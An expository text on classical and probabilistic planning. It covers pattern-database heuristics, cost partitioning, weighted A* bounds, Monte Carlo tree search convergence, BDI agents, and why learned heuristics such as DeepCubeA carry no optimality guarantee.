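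In the delivery task, a pattern containing only the parcel's position gives an estimate of 2 at the start, for one loading and one unloading, because it ignores the van's position. A pattern containing both the parcel and the van gives the true cost of 6, but computing it amounts to solving the whole task in advance. Larger tasks need a pattern between these extremes. For the Rubik's Cube, which has about 4.33 × 10¹⁹ states, Futuhi and Sturtevant use a pattern that keeps only the eight corner pieces. This pattern has 88,179,840 abstract states, and its table takes up 44 megabytes.

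A single pattern database becomes less informative as tasks grow. Its size increases exponentially with the number of variables in the pattern, so a database of reasonable size can cover only a small part of a large task. In Gripper with 1,000 balls, for example, the optimal plan has 2,999 actions. By Helmert and Mattmüller's argument, a pattern that includes 10 of the balls can never give an estimate above 41, because the robot can always move 10 balls with at most 4 × 10 + 1 actions. They show that in all seven domains they studied, the ratio of such a heuristic's estimate to the true cost can get arbitrarily close to zero.

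Adding the estimates from several pattern databases makes the heuristic much more informative. The sum of two estimates never overestimates the distance to the goal if no action changes variables in both patterns, because then no action is counted twice. With a separate pattern for each of the 1,000 balls, every ball contributes 2, one for picking it up and one for putting it down, for a total of 2,000.

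### Cost partitioning

The most useful patterns often overlap. Suppose the van has to take two parcels from the depot to the house. The optimal plan carries both parcels together and costs 8: 2 for loading, 4 for driving through the village and 2 for unloading. One pattern contains the van and the first parcel, and another contains the van and the second. Each gives an estimate of 6. The sum of these estimates, 12, is too high because it includes the drive twice. Their maximum, 6, is admissible but below the optimal cost.

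Cost partitioning solves this problem by dividing the cost of each action between the patterns. If costᵢ(a) is the share of action a's cost that goes to pattern i, the rule is that

cost₁(a) + cost₂(a) + … + costₙ(a) ≤ cost(a) for every action a

The planner computes each pattern's heuristic using only that pattern's share of the costs, then adds up the results. The sum is admissible because an optimal plan is also a valid plan for every pattern. So each heuristic is at most the plan's cost under that pattern's share, and these costs add up to no more than the plan's real cost.

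For the two parcels, the planner could split every driving cost in half and assign the full cost of handling each parcel to that parcel's pattern. Each pattern then gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the sum is 8, the true cost. If the planner instead splits *all* costs in half, each pattern gives 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 3, and the sum is only 6, because half the cost of handling each parcel goes to a pattern that ignores that parcel.

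Katz and Domshlak showed in *Optimal Additive Composition of Abstraction-based Admissible Heuristics* that a planner can find the best partition for a given state in polynomial time. But the best partition differs from state to state, and recomputing it for every state is slow. Seipp, Keller and Helmert (2020) study a faster, greedy method in *Saturated Cost Partitioning for Optimal Classical Planning*. The method goes through the heuristics in order, assigns each one the smallest share of every action's cost that preserves its estimates, and passes the remainder on to the next. In the delivery example, the van can reach the house through the village for 4, so the first pattern needs only 4 of the direct road's cost of 5, which leaves 1 for the second pattern.

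A* can solve more tasks within a time limit using a less accurate heuristic, because spending less time on each state can outweigh having to expand more states. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (Barral, Cappart and colleagues, 2026) ran two baselines that both guarantee optimal plans on 348 tasks from six domains, with 30 minutes for each task. A* solved 285 tasks when it computed a new saturated cost partition at every state, and 157 when it computed a new optimal cost partition instead. The optimal partition did better only in parcel logistics, where it solved 33 tasks to the saturated partition's 26.

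### Weighted A*

In the two-route example, the second heuristic is exactly twice the first: 6 instead of 3 at A, and 4 instead of 2 at B. Multiplying an admissible heuristic by a constant is a standard way to speed up A*. Weighted A*, which Ira Pohl introduced in 1970, selects the open state with the lowest

f′(s) = g(s) + w · h(s), where w ≥ 1

A larger weight on the heuristic makes the search favour states that appear close to the goal over states with a low path cost. The search often finds a plan sooner because it spends less time comparing similar ways to begin one.

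The optimality proof needs only a small change to show what weighted A* guarantees. When the algorithm returns a plan of cost C, some open state v on an optimal path still has a correct g(v). The algorithm chose the goal over v, so

C ≤ g(v) + w · h(v) ≤ w · (g(v) + h*(v)) = w · C*

The plan therefore costs at most w times the optimum. With w = 2, the limit in the example is 8, and weighted A* returns a plan of cost 5. It returns this suboptimal plan for any weight above 4/3, because f′(A) = 1 + 3w then exceeds 5.

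Hart and his co-authors suggested a similar compromise in 1968. For road maps, they proposed estimating the remaining distance as the sum of the east–west and north–south distances to the destination. This sum can exceed the length of the shortest route, but they expected it to give an optimal route most of the time with less computation.

The planner can often prove a tighter bound than the factor w guarantees. In *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search*, Fickert, Gu and Ruml (2022) point out that the lowest unweighted f among the open states is a lower bound on C*. When weighted A* selects the goal in the example, A is still open with an unweighted f of 1 + 3 = 4. No plan can therefore cost less than 4, so the plan of cost 5 costs at most 25% more than the optimum, compared with the 100% allowed by the factor of 2.

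Focal search uses this lower bound to limit which states the planner may expand. The planner can choose any open state whose f is at most w times the lowest f. In the example, the lowest f after expanding B is 4, so with w = 1.2 the limit is 4.8. The goal's f of 5 is above that limit, so the planner has to expand A first, which leads to the optimal plan.

The search can order states by an inadmissible heuristic, or by any other source, and keep its guarantee as long as an admissible heuristic determines which states qualify. The order still has a large effect on speed. An early version always expanded the state that seemed the fewest actions away from the goal. Such states often had a high f, so their successors failed to qualify and the search stalled. Fickert and his colleagues tested more sophisticated rules on 1,652 planning tasks and several puzzles. On most benchmarks, a simple scheme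 that alternates between three differently ordered queues outperformed the two leading earlier algorithms.

### How much an overestimate can cost

Not every inadmissible heuristic is an admissible one multiplied by a known factor. Futuhi and Sturtevant's Theorem 3 gives a bound for any heuristic that is zero at the goal, provided A* can reopen states. If A* returns a plan of cost C, then

C − C* ≤ the maximum of h(v) − h*(v) over the states v on an optimal path

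The cost of the plan A* returns exceeds the optimal cost by at most the heuristic's largest overestimate along an optimal path. When A* selects the goal, some state v on that path is open with a correct g(v), so the plan's cost C is at most g(v) + h(v). The optimal cost C* equals g(v) + h*(v), where h*(v) is the true cost of reaching the goal from v, so C − C* ≤ h(v) − h*(v).

In the example, the optimal path runs through S, A and the goal. With the doubled heuristic and h(S) = 6, the overestimates are 6 − 4 = 2 at S, 6 − 3 = 3 at A, and 0 at the goal. The theorem therefore limits the excess to 3 and the plan's cost to 7. The actual excess is 1, because a plan of cost 5 is available. If the action from B to the goal cost 6 instead of 4, the route through B would cost 7. A and the goal would then both have an f value of 7, and a version of A* that breaks ties in favour of the goal would return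 the plan of cost 7. The bound therefore cannot be lowered in general.

The theorem includes weighted A*'s guarantee as a special case. Multiplying an admissible heuristic by w produces an overestimate of at most (w − 1) · h*(v). On an optimal path, h*(v) is at most C*, so the excess is at most (w − 1) · C*.

An earlier bound by Richard Valenzano and colleagues is the sum of the amounts by which the heuristic violates consistency along the optimal path. If the overestimates at three successive states before the goal are 3, 0 and 3, this sum is 6 because the overestimate drops by 3 twice, whereas Theorem 3 gives a bound of 3. The older bound also covers A* without reopening, where an incorrect g can add to the excess.

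Because the optimal path and h* are usually unknown, Theorem 3 can be used to judge how good a particular plan is only after someone establishes a limit on the heuristic's overestimates, for instance by proving that it is never more than 3 too high in any state.

### Ignoring the cost so far

Greedy best-first search selects the open state with the lowest h and ignores g. In the example, the first heuristic gives 2 at B and 3 at A, so the search expands B, finds the goal and stops with a plan of cost 5. The heuristic is admissible, but that does not guarantee an optimal plan here, because greedy search never compares the cost of a complete plan with a lower bound on the alternatives.

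Even with a perfect heuristic, greedy search is not guaranteed to find an optimal plan. Suppose reaching A costs 10, with 1 left to the goal, and reaching B costs 1, with 2 left. Greedy search would go to A because 1 is less than 2, and return a plan of cost 11 instead of 3. If reaching A cost 1,000, the plan would cost 1,001. The excess has no limit because the search ignores the cost of reaching each state.

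As Futuhi and Sturtevant note, only the ranking of states by h affects greedy search. Halving or squaring every value makes no difference. Dividing every value by 10 can make an inadmissible heuristic admissible, yet greedy search would expand the same states and return the same plan. Greedy search is still complete on finite tasks, since it eventually expands every reachable state unless it finds a plan first.

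### Improving a plan until time runs out

Anytime planners return a first plan quickly and use the remaining time to look for better ones. One example is LAMA, which won the main satisficing track of the 2008 International Planning Competition. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) explains that LAMA starts with greedy best-first search. Once it has a plan, it runs a series of weighted A* searches with decreasing weights, and uses the cost of the best plan so far to discard paths that cannot improve on it.

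Each new search restarts from the initial state. This repeats some work, but continuing the previous search tends to improve the last few actions and leave a bad beginning in place, because most of the promising open states are near the end of the plan already found. Richter and Westphal illustrate this with a small grid in which the first search, with w = 2, finds a path of cost 6. Continuing that search with w = 1.5 expands many more states and finds another path of cost 6. Restarting with w = 1.5 quickly finds the optimal path, which costs 5 and starts in the opposite direction.

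LAMA guides its search with two heuristics, and neither gives a lower bound on cost. One counts landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan. In the delivery task, one landmark is that the parcel is in the van. The other heuristic estimates the cost of a plan for a simplified task in which facts stay true once they become true, but that plan may not have the lowest cost.

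LAMA also adds the estimated number of remaining actions to their estimated cost, because a search guided only by cost can explore long sequences of free actions without getting closer to the goal. With this sum, five free actions count as 5 and two actions that cost 1 each count as 4, so LAMA ranks the more expensive option first. In the 2008 competition, all the other planners that took costs into account did worse than a baseline that ignored them, even though the score depended on plan cost.

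Because these estimates can be too high, even a final search with w = 1 does not prove that its plan is optimal. LAMA can prove optimality only by exhausting the search space. In the two-route example, it would first find the plan of cost 5 and then the one of cost 4. It would then discard every path that already costs 4 or more and run out of states, which would prove that 4 is optimal. On a large task, time usually runs out long before this happens, so the last plan may well be optimal but is not proven to be.

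To close that gap, a planner needs a lower bound equal to the cost of its plan. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) introduced certificates for such bounds, which a separate program can check without trusting the planner. A* can generate them efficiently when it uses pattern databases. The paper leaves cost partitioning, which it calls perhaps the most important technique in optimal planning, for future work.

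## Approximate planning under uncertainty

A planner for an MDP could easily choose the best action in every state if it knew the optimal value function V*. For large problems it has to estimate V*, and what it can still guarantee depends on how it does so.

### Value iteration

Value iteration keeps a table with one number per state and uses the Bellman equation to update every number in each round, as in the delivery example.

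The numbers in the table approach the true values in every discounted problem. If no number is wrong by more than e, an average of next-state values is also wrong by at most e, and discounting reduces this bound to γe. Taking the maximum over the actions cannot increase this bound, because if two lists of numbers differ by at most γe in every position, so do their maxima. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by γ or less.

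If every reward is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ). Starting from a table of zeros, value iteration gets every value to within 0.1 of its optimum after 44 rounds when γ = 0.9, and after 688 rounds when γ = 0.99.

A computer can easily run 688 rounds if the table fits in memory, but often it does not. In a simplified version of Tileworld, a standard test domain, an agent moves around a grid and scores by reaching holes that appear and disappear at random. A state consists of the agent's position and the set of cells that contain holes, so an n × n grid has n² × 2^(n²) states. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (2004), calculated that this gives about a million states for a 4 × 4 grid, 839 million for 5 × 5 and 2.5 trillion for 6 × 6. They put the limit for an exact solution at 4 × 4, or perhaps 5 × 5 on a good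 computer.

### Acting on approximate values

A planner can replace the table with a formula that has far fewer parameters, such as a weighted sum of a few features of the state. Call this formula V̂, and suppose it differs from V* by at most ε in every state. The planner then acts greedily, picking the action that looks best when V̂ replaces V* in the Bellman equation.

To see how much this can cost, let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let Q̂(s, a) be the planner's estimate of it. The two differ by at most γε, because the immediate reward is the same and the error in the next state's value is discounted once. If the planner picks a when the best action is a*, then Q̂(s, a) must be at least Q̂(s, a*), so

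Q*(s, a) ≥ Q̂(s, a) − γε ≥ Q̂(s, a*) − γε ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 2γε

One greedy choice followed by optimal behaviour therefore loses at most 2γε. A second greedy choice loses at most another 2γε, discounted by γ, and so on. The total loss is at most

2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this bound on the loss is 19.8. Rewards between 0 and 1 allow a total of at most 100, so a value function accurate to a thousandth of that range can still lead to a loss of almost a fifth of it. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, ε would have to be about 0.005.

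The ε here is the distance from V*, which is usually unknown. In the similar bound for stopping value iteration, 2ε/(1 − γ), ε was the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, which the planner can measure if it can go through every state.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tightened an earlier bound of this kind by Dimitri Bertsekas. They found the result partly reassuring because it shows that small errors in the values cannot cause arbitrarily bad behaviour. *Upper bounds on policy loss* states the theorem in the form above and adds that the bound is probably loose.

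The bound can be exact, though. Suppose an agent can stay in a bad room, where it earns nothing, or move to a good one, earning 0.198 for the move and for every step after that. With γ = 0.99, both rooms have a true value of 19.8. Let the estimate V̂ be 19.9 for the bad room and 19.7 for the good one, so that the error ε is 0.1. Staying then looks worth 0.99 × 19.9 = 19.701, and moving looks worth 0.198 + 0.99 × 19.7 = 19.701. If the planner always breaks this tie in favour of staying, it never moves, earns nothing and loses the full 19.8.

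Keeping ε small is difficult when the planner computes V̂ by value iteration and has to fit a formula to the new values in each round. If each fit adds an error of up to δ, a largest error of e becomes at most γe + δ after the next round, and over many rounds this limit approaches δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a fitting error of only 0.001 per round can lead to ε = 0.1. The bound also requires the error to be small in *every* state, which a good fit on a sample of states does not guarantee.

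### Sparse sampling

Another way to avoid the table is to plan only for the current state. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) shows that a planner can do this near-optimally in time that does not depend on the number of states. The planner needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state.

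From the current state, the planner simulates each of the k actions C times. It repeats this from each resulting state, to a depth of H. It then assigns the value 0 to the states at depth H and works back up, averaging over the samples of each action and taking the highest average as the state's value.

The sample size C can be independent of the number of states for the same reason that an opinion poll does not need a larger sample in a larger country. A small sample may give very little information about the full distribution of next states, but the planner needs only the average of their values. If each average is off by at most λ, the error at one level is at most γ times the sum of λ and the error one level below. At the top of the tree, the sampling errors total at most λ/(1 − γ), and ignoring everything below depth H adds at most γᴴ times the largest possible value.

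The amount of computation is about (kC)ᴴ, where k is the number of actions, C is the number of samples of each action and H is the search depth. With 4 actions, 10 samples of each and a depth of 5, the tree has 40⁵, or about 100 million, branches at the bottom. This search is still shallow, because with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the first five steps account for only 41% of the maximum total reward.

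The theorem's own settings for C and H are far more demanding. For 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, they use a depth of 79 and about 57 billion samples per action to guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10, so (kC)ᴴ is around 10⁸⁹⁷. These settings are sufficient but not necessary, and Kearns and colleagues describe a way to reduce the running time to its square root by sampling less at deeper levels, though that would still be around 10⁴⁴⁸.

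Any algorithm that relies only on a simulator needs, in the worst case, a number of calls that grows exponentially with the horizon. Suppose one randomly chosen leaf of a binary tree of depth H gives a reward and the others give nothing. Only a simulation that reaches the rewarding leaf reveals where it is, so the planner needs on the order of 2ᴴ calls. Value iteration doesn't avoid the exponential growth either, because it needs a table entry for each state in the tree.

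### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on hopeless actions as on promising ones. If a planner could rule out half the actions at every level, it would reduce the work by a factor of 2ᴴ. Monte Carlo tree search tries to do this by using the results of earlier simulations to choose what to simulate next. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the current state, follow a selection rule through the tree built so far.
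2. On reaching a state that is not in the tree, add it.
3. Continue from there with a simple default policy, such as random actions, and record the total reward.
4. Update the average reward and the number of visits for every state and action along the way.

The best-known selection rule is UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), adapted from the multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance playing the one that has paid best so far against trying the others. UCT treats every state in the tree as such a problem. For rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it picks the action with the highest

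average reward + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the state and n is the number of times the search has tried the action there. Suppose that, after 100 visits, one action has an average of 0.6 from 90 tries and another has an average of 0.5 from 10. Their scores are 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46, so UCT tries the second action again, even though its average is lower.

The bonus of a neglected action keeps growing, because N increases while n does not. UCT therefore returns to every action infinitely often if it runs forever. Kocsis and Szepesvári stated a theorem that, for a finite horizon, the probability of choosing the wrong action at the root goes to zero as the number of simulations grows.

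In experiments on random game trees, UCT found the correct move after a number of simulations roughly equal to the square root of the number of leaves. Alpha-beta search, a standard exact method for two-player games, needed to examine about as many leaf positions. When actions were chosen uniformly at random, the failure rate levelled off at a significant value.

### A chain that traps UCT

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) presents a simple problem in which convergence takes impractically long. An agent makes up to D decisions, each to stop or continue. With D = 16, stopping immediately earns 15/16. Each time the agent continues, the reward for stopping falls by 1/16, reaching 0 at the last decision. Continuing all 16 times earns 1.

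Every early simulation makes continuing look like a mistake. Until UCT reaches the end for the first time, the average for continuing is at least 1/16 below the reward for stopping at every decision before the last. On the run that finally succeeds, the bonus for continuing has to make up this difference each time. Let m_d be the number of earlier runs that continued at least d times. The bonus condition is then

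√(2 ln m_{d−1} / m_d) ≥ 1/D, so m_{d−1} ≥ exp(m_d / 2D²)

A larger bonus also means fewer visits, so at each decision the search must have stopped at least as often as it continued, which gives m_{d−1} ≥ 2m_d. Applying this inequality repeatedly, starting from the last decision, shows that at least 2¹³ = 8,192 runs must have continued twice. The exponential inequality then requires at least e¹⁶ (about 8.9 million) runs that continued once, and more than 10⁷⁵⁰⁰ runs in total. Trying every sequence of 16 choices would take 65,536 runs.

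The doubling step is a later correction to the proof. Coquelin and Munos applied the exponential inequality from the bottom of the chain, where the counts are too small for it to have any effect. With m_d = 2, it gives only e^(2/512) ≈ 1.004. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected the proof and derived a similar, doubly exponential bound for the selection rule in AlphaGo and its successors, assuming that the neural network rates both actions equally. They also point out that the lower bound does not apply to a search that never revisits a finished outcome, because in this chain it would soon run out of ways to stop early.

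Coquelin and Munos propose a safer selection rule with a much larger bonus near the root, which gives an upper bound on the total loss during the search. However, the search then samples both actions almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even if all rewards are 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. In that case, UCT would quickly begin to sample the better branch more often.

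The chain's practical importance depends on how often a good outcome in real problems lies behind a series of bad ones. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that worst-case results of this kind do not explain why UCT does well at Go with a limited number of simulations. But UCT may not be the best choice for other problems. Its bandit rule limits the losses a gambler suffers while learning, whereas in planning a bad simulation wastes only time, and only the final choice matters. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best form of tree search for choosing actions online.

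### How fast tree search converges

The original convergence proof had a gap. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that it used a lemma requiring a kind of independence that does not hold in a tree. In an ordinary bandit problem, each machine's payouts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but in a tree, the reward that follows an action depends on the actions chosen further down, which depend on all the earlier simulations.

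They proved convergence for a modified rule whose bonus grows in proportion to N^(1/4)/n^(1/2), which is faster than UCT's logarithmic bonus. If the search goes to depth H and uses value estimates with an error of at most ε₀ at the bottom, the expected estimate at the root is off by at most

γᴴε₀ + O(1/√n)

where n is now the total number of simulations. With γ = 0.9 and H = 20, the first term is about 12% of the original error. The second halves each time the number of simulations quadruples. The theorem covers problems in which actions have deterministic outcomes, although rewards may be random.

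The O(1/√n) rate hides constants that can depend on the depth of the tree and may be enormous. Coquelin and Munos had earlier considered a bonus of the same form without the depth-dependent constants that Shah and colleagues add, and it also fails on the chain. That version needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ runs on a chain of length 32 by Orseau and Munos's corrected formula, compared with 2³² for exhaustive search. A good convergence rate therefore does not guarantee that the error will be small after any number of simulations a planner could run.

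Later work extends the analysis to harder settings. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves that, in continuous problems with random outcomes, the error shrinks at a rate of n^(−ζ), where n is the number of simulations and ζ is between 0 and 1/2, depending on the depth of the tree and the algorithm's settings. Halving the error takes about 4 times as many simulations if ζ is close to 1/2, but 1,024 times as many if ζ is 0.1. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves convergence for an objective that accounts for risk as well as average reward.

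For POMDPs, where the agent cannot see the state, *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) proves bounds on the probability of a large error after n simulations. In the most favourable case, the probability of overestimating the value at the root by z/√n or more is at most β/z^ξ, and the same holds for underestimating it. After a million simulations, for example, z = 100 corresponds to an error of 0.1. The bound's usefulness then depends on β, which depends on the depth of the tree, the number of actions, the probability of the rarest observation and the difference in value between the best action and the next best, which a planner rarely knows in advance. For continuous observations, such as camera images or distance readings, Kong and Indelman group similar observations together and add a term for the error this causes.

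### Linear values are not enough

The exponential lower bound for sparse sampling came from a tree with no clues. Planners often do have clues, in the form of features that are informative about value, and one might hope that good enough features would make planning easy. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, tested this hope under a very generous assumption. Every state and action comes with a list of d known features, and the optimal values are exactly linear in them:

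Q*(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

The planner is given all the features φ, so only the d weights θ are unknown. If it could observe Q* directly, d well-chosen observations would determine the weights, and hence an optimal action in every state. But the simulator returns only immediate rewards and next states, while Q* also depends on the rewards from acting optimally afterwards.

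Weisz and colleagues proved that any planner that guarantees a good action needs, in the worst case, a number of simulator calls exponential in the smaller of the number of features d and the horizon H. With discounting and no fixed horizon, the number is exponential in d.

The construction relies on the fact that in d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. Each state offers one action for each of these nearly perpendicular directions, and the hidden weight vector points in one of them. The action that matches it is better than the rest, which all have nearly the same value. Near the start the difference is substantial, but there are exponentially many actions to try. At the last step, where the random rewards are, the difference is exponentially small and the planner would have to detect it through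 noise. Even a difference of 0.001 in the probability of a reward takes on the order of a million trials to detect.

Some extra assumptions make planning tractable. If the values of *all* policies are linear in the features, not just those of the optimal policy, a polynomial number of calls is enough. If transitions and rewards are deterministic, an earlier algorithm by Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy makes suboptimal choices at most d times, over any number of episodes. Without further assumptions, a version of value iteration that fits the weights by least squares finds a near-optimal policy with a number of calls that grows roughly as H⁵d^(H+1). This number does not depend on the number of states, but with 10 features and a horizon of 20, the factor d^(H+1) alone is 10²¹.

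The greedy-policy bound guarantees that a planner behaves well once it has an accurate value function, but the lower bound shows that finding such a function can take exponentially long, even when it is among the simplest functions of known features.

### Belief-desire-intention agents

A planner can do without V* instead of approximating it. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents choose a goal, follow a plan for it and use rules to decide when to reconsider. The approach comes from philosophical work on practical reasoning, and researchers developed it at least partly because they considered decision theory too computationally demanding.

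Beliefs are the program's information about the world, desires are the goals or courses of action it could adopt, and intentions are the goals it has committed to. A deliberation procedure selects an intention, and a second procedure finds a plan for it, typically in a library that human designers wrote in advance. The agent then follows the plan without comparing all its options at every step.

The main design choice is how firmly an agent commits to its plan. In Tileworld, a *bold* agent carries out its whole plan before making a new one, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders after every move. If the hole a bold agent is heading for disappears, the agent may waste the rest of the trip. A cautious agent notices the change, but if planning takes time, it can stand still for much of that time. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff found in 1991 that an agent's performance depends on both its commitment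 strategy and how fast its environment changes.

A BDI agent is not necessarily suboptimal. Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, define a plan as obeying a policy if it prescribes the same action as the policy in every state the agent expects to pass through. They prove that a BDI agent's plans obey an optimal policy under these conditions:

- With full observability and deterministic actions, the agent always selects the intention and the plan with the highest reward, and resolves ties in the same way as the policy.
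- With uncertain outcomes, its choices of intention and plan both maximise expected utility.
- With partial observability, the same holds when probability distributions over states take the place of states.

These conditions assume away most of the difficulty. The agent normally chooses an intention before it works out a plan, so it doesn't yet know the intention's net reward. Suppose one hole is worth 10 and is nine steps away, another is worth 8 and is one step away, and each step reduces the reward by 1. An agent that chooses by the value of the hole picks the first and receives a net reward of 1, although the second would have given it 7. To choose correctly, the agent would have to do much of the planning during deliberation.

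An agent that follows an optimal policy also fails to act optimally when things go wrong. A BDI agent's plan covers only the expected states, just as the van's plan does not cover a shut level crossing. The agent therefore has to notice the problem and plan again.

Simari and Parsons also give a conversion in the opposite direction. It assigns increasing rewards to the steps of each plan and runs value iteration to fill in actions for the remaining states. They prove that the resulting policy agrees with all the given plans, though this can hold only if no two plans prescribe different actions in the same state. The conversion could be useful when experts can write good plans for a problem that is too large to solve from scratch. Working out what a BDI agent would do in every state, by contrast, would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly.

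Their earlier Tileworld experiments compared MDP and BDI agents by the share of holes each agent reached before the holes disappeared. Even the smaller grid, 7 × 7, was too large to solve exactly, so the MDP agents used approximations. One considered only the three nearest holes, which reduced the number of states from about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ to fewer than a million. Another combined the solutions of four overlapping 4 × 4 grids centred on the agent. The three-hole version did best and beat the BDI agent, even when the BDI agent could plan instantly. An exact solution would presumably have widened the gap.

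On a 20 × 20 grid, the result reversed. The BDI agent did far better than the MDP approximations when holes changed slowly, and never did worse. The difference shrank as holes began to vanish before any agent could reach them.

This supports the claim that BDI agents scale further, but the larger comparison put the MDP approach at a disadvantage, because the agent that combined small grids could see only three cells in each direction while the BDI agent could see the whole board. Simari and Parsons call their approximations somewhat crude and their results preliminary. They also did not test sparse sampling or any other planner that searches from the current state. The enormous number of states on a 20 × 20 grid would not by itself have been an obstacle for such planners.

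## Why learned heuristics and policies carry no guarantee

When a table of values would not fit in memory, a planner can instead use a neural network trained on examples. The network gives an estimate for any state, including those not seen in training, and on several puzzles it guides search better than older heuristics that need far more memory. But an admissible heuristic must never overestimate, and training only makes the errors small on average, so it does not guarantee admissibility.

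### What training minimises

Supervised training starts from tasks that another planner has already solved. Every state s on an optimal plan supplies one example, consisting of the state and its true remaining cost h*(s). The training program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared error over n such examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ (h(sᵢ) − h*(sᵢ))²

Training with squared error penalises an overestimate of 1 as much as an underestimate of 1. A network of limited size also cannot distinguish all states. If it gives the same output for two states whose true costs are 10 and 12, the squared error is lowest at 11, which is too high for the first state. Overestimates are therefore normal even when training works well.

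Suppose a heuristic is exact in 999,999 states out of a million and 10 too high in the other. Its average error is 0.00001, and a random check of 1,000 states has a 99.9% chance of missing the error. But if the only optimal plan passes through that state, A* can return a plan that costs up to 10 more than the optimum.

*A Differentiable Loss Function for Learning Heuristics in A\** (Chrestien, Komenda and colleagues, 2022) points out another gap in training on solved tasks. The examples usually come from optimal plans, so even zero error on them puts no limit on the estimates for other states. On the training task, this only slows the search, because A* may expand useless states that look good. In a new task, however, the optimal plan may run through the kinds of states that the training examples left out. The paper proposes a loss that counts how often a state off the optimal plan has an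 f value no higher than a state on it. In mazes and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, this cut the number of expanded states by up to half, but the loss still constrains the heuristic only on the training tasks.

Researchers can also train a network to satisfy the conditions for optimality directly. *Learning Heuristics for A\** (Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković, 2022) does this for consistency, which requires one inequality to hold for each edge of a graph. After training on graphs with 16 nodes, the network satisfied 99.5% of the inequalities on dense graphs with 256 nodes, yet A* returned paths that were on average 52.8% longer than the shortest path. Such a graph has about 11,000 edges, so 0.5% is at least 50 violations, and the percentage does not measure their size. On sparse graphs with 256 nodes, the network satisfied 99.8% of the inequalities, and the paths were on average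 only 0.09% longer than the shortest path.

### DeepCubeA

The best-known learned heuristic for a puzzle is probably DeepCubeA, which Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues presented in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (2019). It needed no solved examples. The training program started from the solved cube and made between 1 and 30 random turns to produce each training state. It then computed a target for that state s from the network's own estimates for the 12 states s′ that are one turn away:

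target(s) = min over s′ of [1 + h(s′)], with h = 0 for the solved cube

This is value iteration with a network in place of the table. A cube one turn from solved gets the correct target of 1 immediately, and accurate values then spread to harder states. Errors can spread the same way, because most targets are estimates. Training took 36 hours and covered 10 billion examples.

To solve a cube, DeepCubeA ranks states by 0.6 · g(s) + h(s) and expands the 10,000 best at once. Weighted A* with w = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 ranks states in the same order. With an admissible heuristic, weighted A* would guarantee a solution at most 67% longer than the shortest, but DeepCubeA's heuristic is not admissible. When Agostinelli and his co-authors tested it on 100,000 scrambled cubes, it overestimated the true distance for 33.2% of them. Only 2.6% of the estimates were more than one turn too high, and the average overestimate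 was 0.24 turns.

DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 randomly scrambled cubes in its test set. Its solution was a shortest one in 60.3% of cases, two turns too long in 36.4% and four turns too long in 3.3%. (The excess is always even because each quarter turn switches the arrangement between odd and even.) Shortest solutions take about 21 turns on average, so these results are much better than a guarantee of at most 67% extra length would require. But without a guarantee, nobody can tell from DeepCubeA's output alone whether a particular solution is a shortest one.

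Success on random tasks can be a poor guide to success on hard ones. In the 15 puzzle, where numbered tiles slide around a 4 × 4 grid, DeepCubeA found a shortest solution for 99.4% of random states. It found one for only three of the 17 states furthest from the goal, and its solutions for those 17 were 2.8 moves too long on average. On the Rubik's Cube, DeepCubeA did better on the hardest states than on random ones, finding shortest solutions for all three that were tested.

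Researchers can measure how often a learned planner finds a shortest solution only when another planner can find the shortest solutions for comparison. On the 24 puzzle, an optimal solver took 71 minutes on average, while DeepCubeA took 19 seconds and found a shortest solution 97% of the time. For the 35 puzzle, no practical optimal solver existed, so Agostinelli and his co-authors could not determine how many of DeepCubeA's solutions were the shortest.

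Later programs did better on the same 1,000 cubes. *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021) reports shortest solutions for 69.6%. Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, reached 98.4% by running 26 networks and keeping the shortest solution any of them found. Each network guided a beam search, which generated all the neighbours of the states it held, kept the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) that looked best and discarded the rest.

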